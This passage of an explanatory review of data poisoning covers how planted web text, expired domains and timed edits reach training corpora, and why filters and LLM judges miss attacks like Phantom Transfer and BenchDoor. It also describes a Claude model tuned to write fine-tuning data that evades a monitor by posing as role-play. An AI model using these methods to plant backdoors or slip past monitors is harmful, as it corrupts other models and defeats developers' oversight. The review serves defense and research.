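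The proportion of poisoned data clearly mattered in some older experiments that Clarke and colleagues review. In one, attackers who poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data failed to plant a backdoor that worked on every kind of harmful request. In another, a model picked up a trait from a teacher model's outputs that were unrelated to the trait, and replacing a quarter of them with an unbiased teacher's outputs nearly stopped the transfer. Proportion also mattered in Phantom Transfer, an attack covered below with the tests of data screening.

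The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, seems to determine whether an attack works when the trigger is distinctive and the clean data gives no evidence about what should follow it. Adding more clean pages doesn't contradict what the model learned about the trigger, because the trigger never appears in them. When there is no trigger, clean examples train the model toward the opposite of what the attacker wants, so their share matters. The result for preference data doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because that attack had a trigger. For a defender, the safer assumption is that adding clean data will not protect a model from a backdoor with a rare trigger.

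How far these results apply to leading models is uncertain. In these experiments, the largest models trained from scratch on poisoned text had 13 billion weights for the nonsense backdoor and 4 billion for the terminal command. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in their main experiment. But they trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, while developers usually train larger models on more. The 4-billion-weight model was therefore trained on about 25 tokens per weight and the smallest on about 167, and the experiment can't show what happens when model and dataset grow together.

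Modern models are also trained on far more text for their size than the ones in the nonsense experiment, which got at most 40 tokens per weight. A 7-billion-weight model trained on all of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would get nearly 850. In that mix, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about one token in 14 million. That might still be enough if the count matters rather than the proportion, but nobody has published a test at that ratio. Researchers also haven't shown that a pretraining backdoor survives the additional stage of training on selected high-quality text that many developers now use. Nor have they shown that such a backdoor can produce subtle sabotage, such as a security flaw tailored to each project, instead of a fixed command.

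Both pretraining teams also added their poisoned text directly to a finished dataset. An outsider's text would first have to get onto a crawled page and survive the filters, a step other researchers have studied using comments on web pages. Since 250 documents would have to reach the dataset, an attacker would probably have to publish more than that.

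## Measurements of the web: how poisoned text enters a corpus

Some researchers have estimated how often text planted on the web would reach a training dataset, and others have searched public archives for poison that people have already published.

### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to get chosen content into a dataset without guessing which pages a crawler will visit.

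The first attack exploits datasets that consist of links. Many large image collections contain only web addresses and captions, because distributing the pictures would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture.

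At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000. COYO-700M, a newer collection, took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The researchers bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify the targeted image 60% of the time.

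The second route is to edit a source just before someone copies it. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is present when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot even after editors revert it. The program worked through articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. They calculated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits and acknowledged that bans and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

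The maintainers of six image datasets responded by publishing cryptographic hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three collections released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness in Wikipedia's snapshots. The paper suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until trusted moderators had reviewed recent edits.

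Carlini and colleagues also looked for past attacks by checking two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found an advertiser's placeholder page but no poisoning.

### The odds for a planted comment

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data, and most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how attackers could poison those pages through comment sections, where strangers can add text to sites they don't own. They multiplied three probabilities to estimate the chance that text an attacker tried to post on a randomly chosen page would end up in training data.

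| Step | How the researchers measured it | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | Searched 181,857 Common Crawl pages for comment systems | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | Replaced real comments in saved pages with planted ones, then ran the extraction tool used for Olmo 3 | 71.9% |
| The page passes filtering | Applied Olmo 3's filters | 5.5% |
| All three | Multiplied the shares | 0.13% |

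The filtering figure combines three stages. Simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained.

At these odds, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to plant 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for the nonsense backdoor. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments, which an automated program could easily post.

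Both figures are probably too low. To avoid harming real sites, the team worked on saved pages and its own test sites, so its estimate leaves out text that moderators and spam filters would remove. Many comment sections also require an account, and in a separate count only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without one.

The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. The documents in the nonsense experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. Graf and colleagues checked for duplicates among whole pages. A pipeline that also removes repeated passages might delete a comment pasted onto thousands of pages, unless the attacker varied the wording.

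The filters evaluated each page as a whole, so the content of the comment mattered little. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often. A developer could make this attack much harder by removing comments before filtering, or by filtering them separately from the main text, but this would lose useful discussions along with the spam.

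### What cleaning stops and what it lets through

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they turned out not to be a workable way to poison a corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertising networks insert their content with JavaScript after a page loads and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran scripts. Most advertisements appeared inside frames that keep their content separate from the page's text, and none of the text outside those frames came from an advertiser.

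Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This step removed most artificial-looking poison, though it wasn't designed as a defense. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a nonsense trigger word in 6.7%. Ordinary claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting may protect against backdoors with strange triggers, but much less against a false claim in fluent English.

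### What the comments did to trained models

Graf and colleagues next trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text containing such claims, which favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favoring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size.

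| Model size | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.1% poison | Instruction-tuned, 0.001% poison | Instruction-tuned, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Pretraining on the claims clearly shifted the models' preferences, and at the lowest dose the larger models shifted more. Instruction tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The claims in these runs looked like chat transcripts, so a filter could easily spot them. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the largest model kept none of the shift.

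An attacker would gain little for the effort required. For the largest model, the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 surviving comments. At the same odds, getting that many comments through would take nearly 8 million attempts on random pages, or about 260,000 on pages with comments. After instruction tuning, the shift was 2.3 points, which may be partly chance. The terminal-command backdoor survived clean post-training far better, so these results don't show that instruction tuning removes poison in general.

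### Poison that crawlers have already collected

Some website owners now poison crawlers deliberately. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied three tools they use in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain supplies normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to crawlers. According to a source quoted by The Register and cited by Futurism, the people behind Poison Fountain work for major US AI companies.

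Zhang and colleagues collected eight addresses where Reddit users said such tools were running, then downloaded every copy in Common Crawl. Three of the addresses yielded 564 different poisoned documents: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a homemade tarpit and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The true total is probably higher, because the search could not find websites that pass on Poison Fountain's output without announcing it.

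The 564 documents are unlikely to create a backdoor, even though 250 were enough in the nonsense experiment. Those 250 all paired the same trigger with the same response, whereas a tarpit produces unrelated scraps of text. Poison Fountain's errors have no common trigger either, so the training data would contain far more correct code than faulty code on the same subjects.

However, ordinary cleaning would do little to remove Poison Fountain's code. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of the samples they checked, yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters built for StarCoder2, an open coding model, almost the same rate as raw GitHub files (95.0%). Those filters process code repositories rather than web pages, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to a site such as GitHub before these filters would process it. Tarpit text was easier to remove, but in one test a trivial formatting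 change raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Propaganda networks publish on a larger scale. Pravda is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, reports that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab thinks the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, so removing the network's own pages from a crawl would not remove every trace of it.

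### From the archive into training

A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model. Zhang and colleagues found only one tarpit page in FineWeb, a large public training dataset made from Common Crawl. This shows that such a page can pass real filters, but not that it affected any model.

DFRLab looked for traces in a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could produce the rest. The model reproduced a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a fake news site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda's influence this way, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data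 ended.

The RT result is strong evidence that the article was in the training data, though the model may have learned it from copies on other sites. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret because Meta may have filtered out the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much more state-written text in CulturaX, another public dataset. Among its Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long passages with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. Only 12% of these matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a list of blocked domains would miss most of them. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from the government articles between 3% and 10% of the time, which suggests that their developers had trained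 them on this text too.

Such text can become more prominent without anyone planting more of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, tracked government-linked news outlets in FineWeb, including both editorially controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters. The controlled outlets' share of this group's English pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase happened because independent publishers blocked crawlers. Together, the two kinds of outlet supplied 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages.

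### Whether a model changed

Many reports of poisoned chatbots describe the effects of live web search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating the story within 24 hours, too soon for a developer to have trained and released new models. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In both cases, a search engine could fix this by removing the page from its results.

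The best-known claim about Pravda has the same weakness. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this in its headline as an attack on training data. But the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data", meaning what a chatbot looks up.

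*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested the claim again in April 2025 with four chatbots connected to search. Only 5% of 416 answers supported the disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations were in answers to obscure questions that reputable outlets had not covered, and the researchers concluded that gaps in available information explained the citations better than deliberate manipulation of the models. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as false. Their own test used only 13 questions and came soon after Common Crawl began collecting Pravda pages in large numbers, so it is weak evidence about models trained since then.

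The best evidence that published propaganda can change a model through training comes from Waight and colleagues. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, on government-scripted Chinese news. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The experiment concentrated these articles, whereas ordinary pretraining would scatter them among billions of other pages.

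The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Waight and colleagues report on the project's website that, in blind comparisons, human raters judged a model's Chinese answers more favorable to China than its English ones 75.3% of the time. Ordinary differences between Chinese and English writing could explain some of that gap. The researchers believe the influence so far has been an unintentional side effect of governments trying to persuade human readers.

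Nobody has traced deliberately planted text from a web page through training to a changed answer in a released model. To do that for the Pravda network, researchers would need to question a model with search turned off and compare its answers with those of a model trained on the same data minus the network's articles. Few outsiders could afford to train the second model, and developers who distrust a source have little reason to train on it just to measure the harm. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of this open multilingual model filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data.

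## Tests of data screening: filters, classifiers and LLM judges

A developer can refuse data from sources it distrusts, but poisoned text can also arrive through a respectable website, a data vendor or a volunteer. To catch that text, the developer has to screen individual examples. Screening happens before training, so a filter that works keeps the developer from discovering a backdoor only after the model is trained.

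Each screening method assumes that poison differs from clean data in a particular way. An attacker who knows the assumption can write poison that violates it, so a filter's recall is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker had prepared for that filter.

### What each method looks for

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in a new dataset and in a reference dataset the developer trusts. If a made-up word appears in 300 of a vendor's examples and never in the reference, the filter flags those 300. This works well for triggers made of unusual words. It would probably miss the bank's name in the coding-assistant example, because code written for banks normally mentions banks.

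A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts badly. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σₜ log p(xₜ))

where p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t after processing the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Random characters score far higher. A related method uses the loss. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, then flags the examples whose answers the model still predicts worst. Both methods assume that poison is harder to predict than clean data.

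Other filters group examples by a model's internal representations. The model turns each example into a list of numbers, and similar examples get similar lists. Activation clustering sorts the lists into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction v along which the lists vary most and gives each example a score:

sᵢ = (v · (hᵢ − h̄))²

Here hᵢ is the example's list and h̄ is the average list. If a few hundred poisoned examples all differ from the rest in the same way, they can produce much of the variation along v, and their scores will be high. These methods work without a list of suspicious words, but only if the poisoned examples are a minority and differ clearly from the rest.

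A trained classifier learns from examples labeled as poisoned or clean, so it is best at recognizing attacks like those in its training set.

An LLM judge is a language model that reviews the data under written instructions. It can respond to the meaning of an example as well as its wording. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to decide, for each row of a fine-tuning dataset, whether a model trained on many similar rows would drift toward behavior its developers don't want. This is harder than judging whether the row itself is offensive, because the judge has to predict the result of training.

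### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. On average, the filter misses 12 or 13 poisoned documents and flags about 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 420 flagged documents is poisoned.

This is a poor result for a developer who wants to investigate the flagged documents, because a reviewer reading one a minute would need about 42 working weeks to finish. But the developer could delete them unread and lose 0.1% of the corpus. The main risk is that the clean documents among them might come disproportionately from a rare language or an unusual technical subject. Deletion would stop the nonsense backdoor described earlier, which failed even with 100 poisoned documents.

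An attacker can respond to a filter by planting more documents. For k documents to survive a filter with recall r, the attacker must plant about k / (1 − r). For 250 to survive at 95% recall, the attacker must plant 5,000, which is 20 times as many as without the filter. That would take about 3.8 million attempts on random pages, or about 126,000 on pages known to have comments, at the odds Graf and colleagues measured for planted comments. An automated program might manage 126,000 attempts, but so many near-identical comments would give moderators and spam filters more chances to catch them.

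The attacker needs 500 documents if the filter's recall is 50%, but only 266 if it is 6%. The formula treats detections as independent, but documents from one attacker often share a template, so in practice a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

Fine-tuning data is much easier to review. In the largest dataset that Bowers and colleagues used for their safety classifier, about 32 of 33,000 examples were poisoned. The same filter would flag roughly 30 of these and 33 clean ones. One person could read all 63 in an afternoon, and the one or two poisoned examples the filter missed would probably be too few to create the backdoor. A company that can screen carefully at only one stage would benefit more from screening its fine-tuning data.

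### Poison that filters caught

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) first tested its filters on other researchers' published attacks. Some filters had no information about the attack and others had a great deal. The uninformed judge, GPT-5.1-mini, read 1,000 examples to pick out suspicious themes, then removed the examples that matched them. The informed judge received a description of the attack and its target. The informed word-frequency filter compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset, which a real developer would rarely have.

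| Poison | Was the filter informed? | Word-frequency recall | LLM judge recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggered by the made-up word "BadMagick" | No | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Two datasets with answers in code | Yes | Not tested | 100% |

False positive rates in these tests were also low. The highest was 6.0%, for the judge on the "BadMagick" data, because some examples without the trigger also contained objectionable answers.

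The first result matters most in practice because the filters used no information about the attack. A developer who runs even a simple word count can stop an attacker who relies on a conspicuous trigger. The word count failed on the Israeli dishes, presumably because food names don't stand out in a set of ordinary questions.

The coded answers come from Davies and colleagues, who showed that harmless-looking variations in answers can carry hidden information past a monitor that checks one example at a time. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks and, for each, mixed 1,035 coded examples with 1,035 ordinary ones. The judge, GPT-5 in this test, removed every coded example and kept every ordinary one. But it had been given the codebook, which a real attacker would keep secret. The mathematical results described later concern the limits of checking examples one by one when the defender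 lacks such knowledge.

### From subliminal learning to Phantom Transfer

Some training data can pass on a trait without mentioning it, which Anthropic researchers call subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls. The same process can transmit misaligned behavior. It worked only when teacher and student started from the same base model, so an attacker would have to know which model the victim planned to train. Finding this out is easy if the victim builds on a popular open model, but much harder if the victim trains its own.

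Phantom Transfer removes this restriction. Draganov and colleagues started with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions. They told a teacher model to answer briefly and gave it a hidden instruction to feel positive about one target: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target. GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining example three times for positive feeling toward the target, and they discarded any example with a rating above zero.

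The examples that survived look like training data for short answers. One from the United Kingdom set converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit and answers "59°". Yet training on these sets changed the models' stated preferences. The researchers asked each model 50 variations of a request to name its favorite religion, leader or country, depending on the target. GPT-4.1 trained on the Reagan data from Google's Gemma 3 named Reagan about 80% of the time, while models trained on clean answers almost never did. The attack also transferred unevenly to models from several other families. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma 4 only 6%.

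The filters that had done well on the older attacks found almost none of this poison. The ranges below cover the four targets.

| Filter | Recall on Phantom Transfer |
|---|---|
| Word frequency, uninformed | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% |
| LLM judge, uninformed | 0.1–1.2% |
| LLM judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% |

Even these figures overstate how well the filters worked. On a clean dataset of the same kind, the uninformed word count flagged 3.6% of examples, so it detected poison little better than random selection would. The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of the clean examples, a higher share than in any of the poisoned sets.

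The attacker in this experiment had adapted to the defense about as fully as possible. Before the data reached the defender, the attacker had used GPT-5.1-mini, with an explanation of the attack, to remove everything the model could recognize. The defender's informed judge was the same model with similar instructions, so it had little left to find. The low recall is therefore less surprising than the fact that the remaining examples still worked. A different or stronger judge might catch more.

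### What survived cleaning

Draganov and colleagues also trained models on the data after applying each defense. The strongest general defense was paraphrasing, in which GPT-5.1-mini rewrote every answer in the dataset. The table shows how often models trained on data from Gemma 3 named the attacker's target. The comparison dataset had 10% of its examples removed at random.

| Model and target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
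|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judge lowered the average rate from 58% to 51%, and paraphrasing lowered it to 36%. The paper describes the reductions as marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. It cut the rate by more than two-thirds in one case, but in another the rate went up, so some of these differences are probably noise.

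The paper lists 11 defenses that failed, including the random removal. Four others group examples by their representations. After these were applied, GPT-4.1 mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time, about as often as without them. But every example in these datasets came from the poisoned teacher, so there was no clean majority to distinguish the poison from. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well the grouping methods would work against a few hundred such examples in a large clean dataset.

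The last defense was a classifier trained on samples from all four poisoned datasets and a clean one. It identified the right dataset about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every example it did not label clean cut the Stalin rate from 59% to zero and roughly halved the Catholicism rate, but had no effect for the United Kingdom. So the data contained some learnable pattern. A real developer would not have samples of the attack to train on, and a classifier this weak would presumably throw out a lot of clean data.

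Nobody has identified what the poison consists of. It can't be only exact wording, since it survived paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations during pretraining between certain topics and subtle habits of phrasing and framing. This would explain why the attack crosses model families, and why answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a story, carried more of the effect than answers to factual questions. It is harder to explain why students usually picked up less of the target sentiment when the researchers pushed the teacher's internal activity directly toward it, even though the teacher's answers then expressed it openly.

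### How much of the dataset the attacker needs

Phantom Transfer's success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The basic attack has no trigger, so training on clean answers weakens it.

The attack therefore suits a vendor who supplies a whole dataset, or anyone who publishes one that developers use unchanged, but not someone who can slip only a few dozen examples into a large collection. A company could weaken the basic attack by mixing examples from several independent suppliers.

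Mixing in clean data is less reassuring when the poison has a trigger. A backdoored version of the dataset combined 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones. For the poisoned examples, the teacher rewrote users' requests under a hidden pro-Reagan instruction and answered them under a hidden pro-Catholic one. Models trained on the mix named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the effect. The attack was not fully controllable, though, and worked much less well when the two subjects were reversed.

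### Questioning the model afterwards

Because the filters failed, Draganov and colleagues also audited the trained models. The simplest method, which did best, was to ask a model direct questions, such as what its favorite thing was, and have GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed off. GPT-5 flagged every evaluation of a model poisoned with the basic pro-Reagan attack, but it also flagged 30% of the evaluations of an unpoisoned model, so a developer would have to follow up many false alarms.

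Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another over several steps, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Prefill audits, which start a sentence such as "My loyalty is to" and let the model finish it, gave mixed results. Direct questions and prefill audits both did much worse on the backdoored models, because an auditor who never mentions Reagan sees little unusual behavior. Scanners that search finished models for unknown triggers are meant to address this.

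The practical danger of Phantom Transfer is still uncertain. The main tests measured which favorite a model named, which is very different from getting a coding agent to delete files. All the answers in the training data were short, which a developer who wanted long ones would notice. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing wrong when they read the samples, but they did not test human reviewers. Reviewers who compared a few hundred examples side by side might notice a shared tone that an LLM judge rating one example at a time would miss.

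### Poison that looks too ordinary

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who give developers a reason to choose poisoned data. The attacker publishes either a benchmark or a training dataset that raises scores on someone else's benchmark, with a backdoor hidden in it. The researchers trained two small models on such data for three tasks, with between 2% and 10% of the attacker's data poisoned. Scores rose in all 30 combinations they tried, and the backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts with the trigger.

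They then used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to calculate the perplexity of poisoned and clean inputs. They allowed the filter to flag up to 5% of the clean ones.

| Task | Trigger | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Changed format of the option labels | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Judging the mood of tweets | The subject of AI | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
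| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | Self-harm prevention or drug safety | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

A filter that chose at random would have caught about 5%. This one did worse because it relied on poisoned inputs being harder to predict than clean ones, and in this attack they were easier. Two of the triggers were topics, so the attacker could choose natural sentences about them and change only the answers. Wu and colleagues don't describe adjusting the poison to get past either of the filters they tried.

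The second filter looked for examples with a high loss after training, and it did even worse than the first. For the tweets and the sensitive questions, practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. This is probably because every poisoned tweet has the same answer, so the model quickly learns the rule and predicts those answers almost perfectly, while judging whether a clean tweet is positive is harder.

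Wu and colleagues observe that filtering in the opposite direction, for unusually low loss, might work. On their figures, such a filter would have separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly in two of the three tasks, but they worked this out after the fact, knowing which examples were poisoned. A developer who doesn't know the direction would have to flag both extremes, and many clean examples have a low loss because they are easy or repetitive. An attacker who expected the check could vary the poisoned answers to evade it. Even so, the test takes little effort to run on a fine-tuning dataset, though a developer who expects poisoned text to look strange would not run it.

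The researchers also had three language models rewrite the poisoned questions. This removed rare tokens from every example and invisible characters from nearly all, but the AI topic remained in at least 99.58% of examples and the changed option labels remained in all of them. These results match what Graf and colleagues found on web pages. An attacker can get around rewriting by choosing a trigger that is part of the text's meaning.

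### Poison from volunteers

Companies also collect training examples from their users. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) imagined a contributor who wants to steal the other contributors' questions. This person submits examples in which the prompt asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and the answer is a real question. The model learns to respond to such prompts by reproducing questions from its training data. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights reproduced 8.4% of the mathematics questions almost word for word when 100 of these examples were added to 5,040 clean ones, compared with 2.4% when none were added.

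The researchers tried three detectors of unusual text and an LLM judge on this mix. The detectors flagged the 2% of examples that looked strangest, and several versions caught no poison. The best one, CVDD, examined only the answers. It caught 38.8% of the poison, and about 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The judge, which assessed each example for quality, safety and privacy, caught 4.1% of the poison. Fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, about the same as random selection would achieve.

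Another detector, DATE, reached 40% recall when it examined only the requests, but this figure is misleading. The researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors. The published percentages imply that only about five different poisoned requests remained, and that DATE flagged two of them along with about 100 clean requests.

A simpler defense, counting repeated requests before removing duplicates, might have exposed the whole attack. If 100 poisoned examples contained only about five different requests, each request appeared about 20 times. An attacker who expected this check could reword the requests. Furukawa and Oprea describe no attempt to tune the poison against the filters, so the attack escaped because the detectors screened for odd content and the poison consisted of sensible questions about mathematics.

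### AI agents that are not looking for poison

Capable AI models could in principle notice bad data while they work with it. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested this in *Distributed Denial of Science*, using agents that were analyzing datasets, not training on them. The researchers falsified datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made them available through the agents' search tools. They then asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to research each subject.

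The agents downloaded the falsified dataset in 84% of 450 runs but flagged a problem in only about 7% of those runs. When they did, they usually attributed it to a mistake in the research rather than manipulation. In one run, an agent wrongly claimed that the falsified study had been registered in advance. Prompts that asked for a more critical analysis made agents less likely to download the dataset but had no reliable effect on whether they recognized the manipulation.

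Detection rose to 77% when the researchers gave the agents an audit procedure. The agents had to look for publications that used the dataset, examine signs of its reputation, calculate simple statistics, compare it with related datasets and consider whether someone had manipulated it. With this procedure, they never accepted the false conclusion without reservation. The most informative signs were disagreement with related datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values.

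Instructions helped much more here than they helped the judge in Phantom Transfer. One likely reason is that the people who falsified these datasets had not tested them against the audit, whereas the Phantom Transfer data had already passed through the judge's own model. The tasks also differ, since a table of accident rates can contradict another table, but there may be no second source to compare with 50,000 short answers. A developer can still create a comparison by asking two suppliers for the same kind of examples and investigating where they differ.

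### Attackers who practice against the filter

Researchers knew that attackers could adapt to filters before they studied the problem in language models. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022; first posted in 2018) showed that attackers could beat filters on simple classification tasks by designing the poison to evade them.

Language models make this kind of preparation easier because attackers can automate it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a test at Anthropic that deliberately favored the attacker. A Claude model had to write fine-tuning examples that would get past a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practice against the monitor, which resembled the company's production monitors. After enough attempts, Claude succeeded,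 mostly by disguising the bad behavior as fiction or role-play. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and monitoring is one of several defenses it uses. The researchers suggest using such examples to test and improve future monitors.

A judge also has trouble when no single example is objectionable. Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples in which a user named Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets a real name from an 1838 book that is no longer in use. When the training data contained only 600 of these examples, at most 10% of a model's answers to Michael on other subjects sounded like a 19th-century person's. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use, the figure was 72% for one model and 77% for another. Each example is a correct answer to a harmless question, and a screen can detect the pattern only by comparing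 Michael's answers with everyone else's. A screen that examines the whole dataset therefore has a better chance of catching it than one that checks each row separately.

How much an attacker can practice evading a filter depends on their access. Someone who posts comments on web pages gets no feedback from the developer's filter, but can test the comments on published filters, such as those for Olmo 3, or on a commercial model that the developer is likely to use as a judge. A vendor who is told why each rejected example failed can learn from every delivery. An insider may be able to run the real filter as often as needed.

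A developer can make it harder to rehearse an attack against its screening by keeping the judge's instructions private, rejecting whole batches without saying which examples failed, and limiting how often a supplier can resubmit. It can also keep one screening method secret from suppliers and most staff. If a batch passes the usual filter but fails the secret one, the developer has reason to look more closely at the supplier.

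## Tests of finished models: trigger scanners and audits

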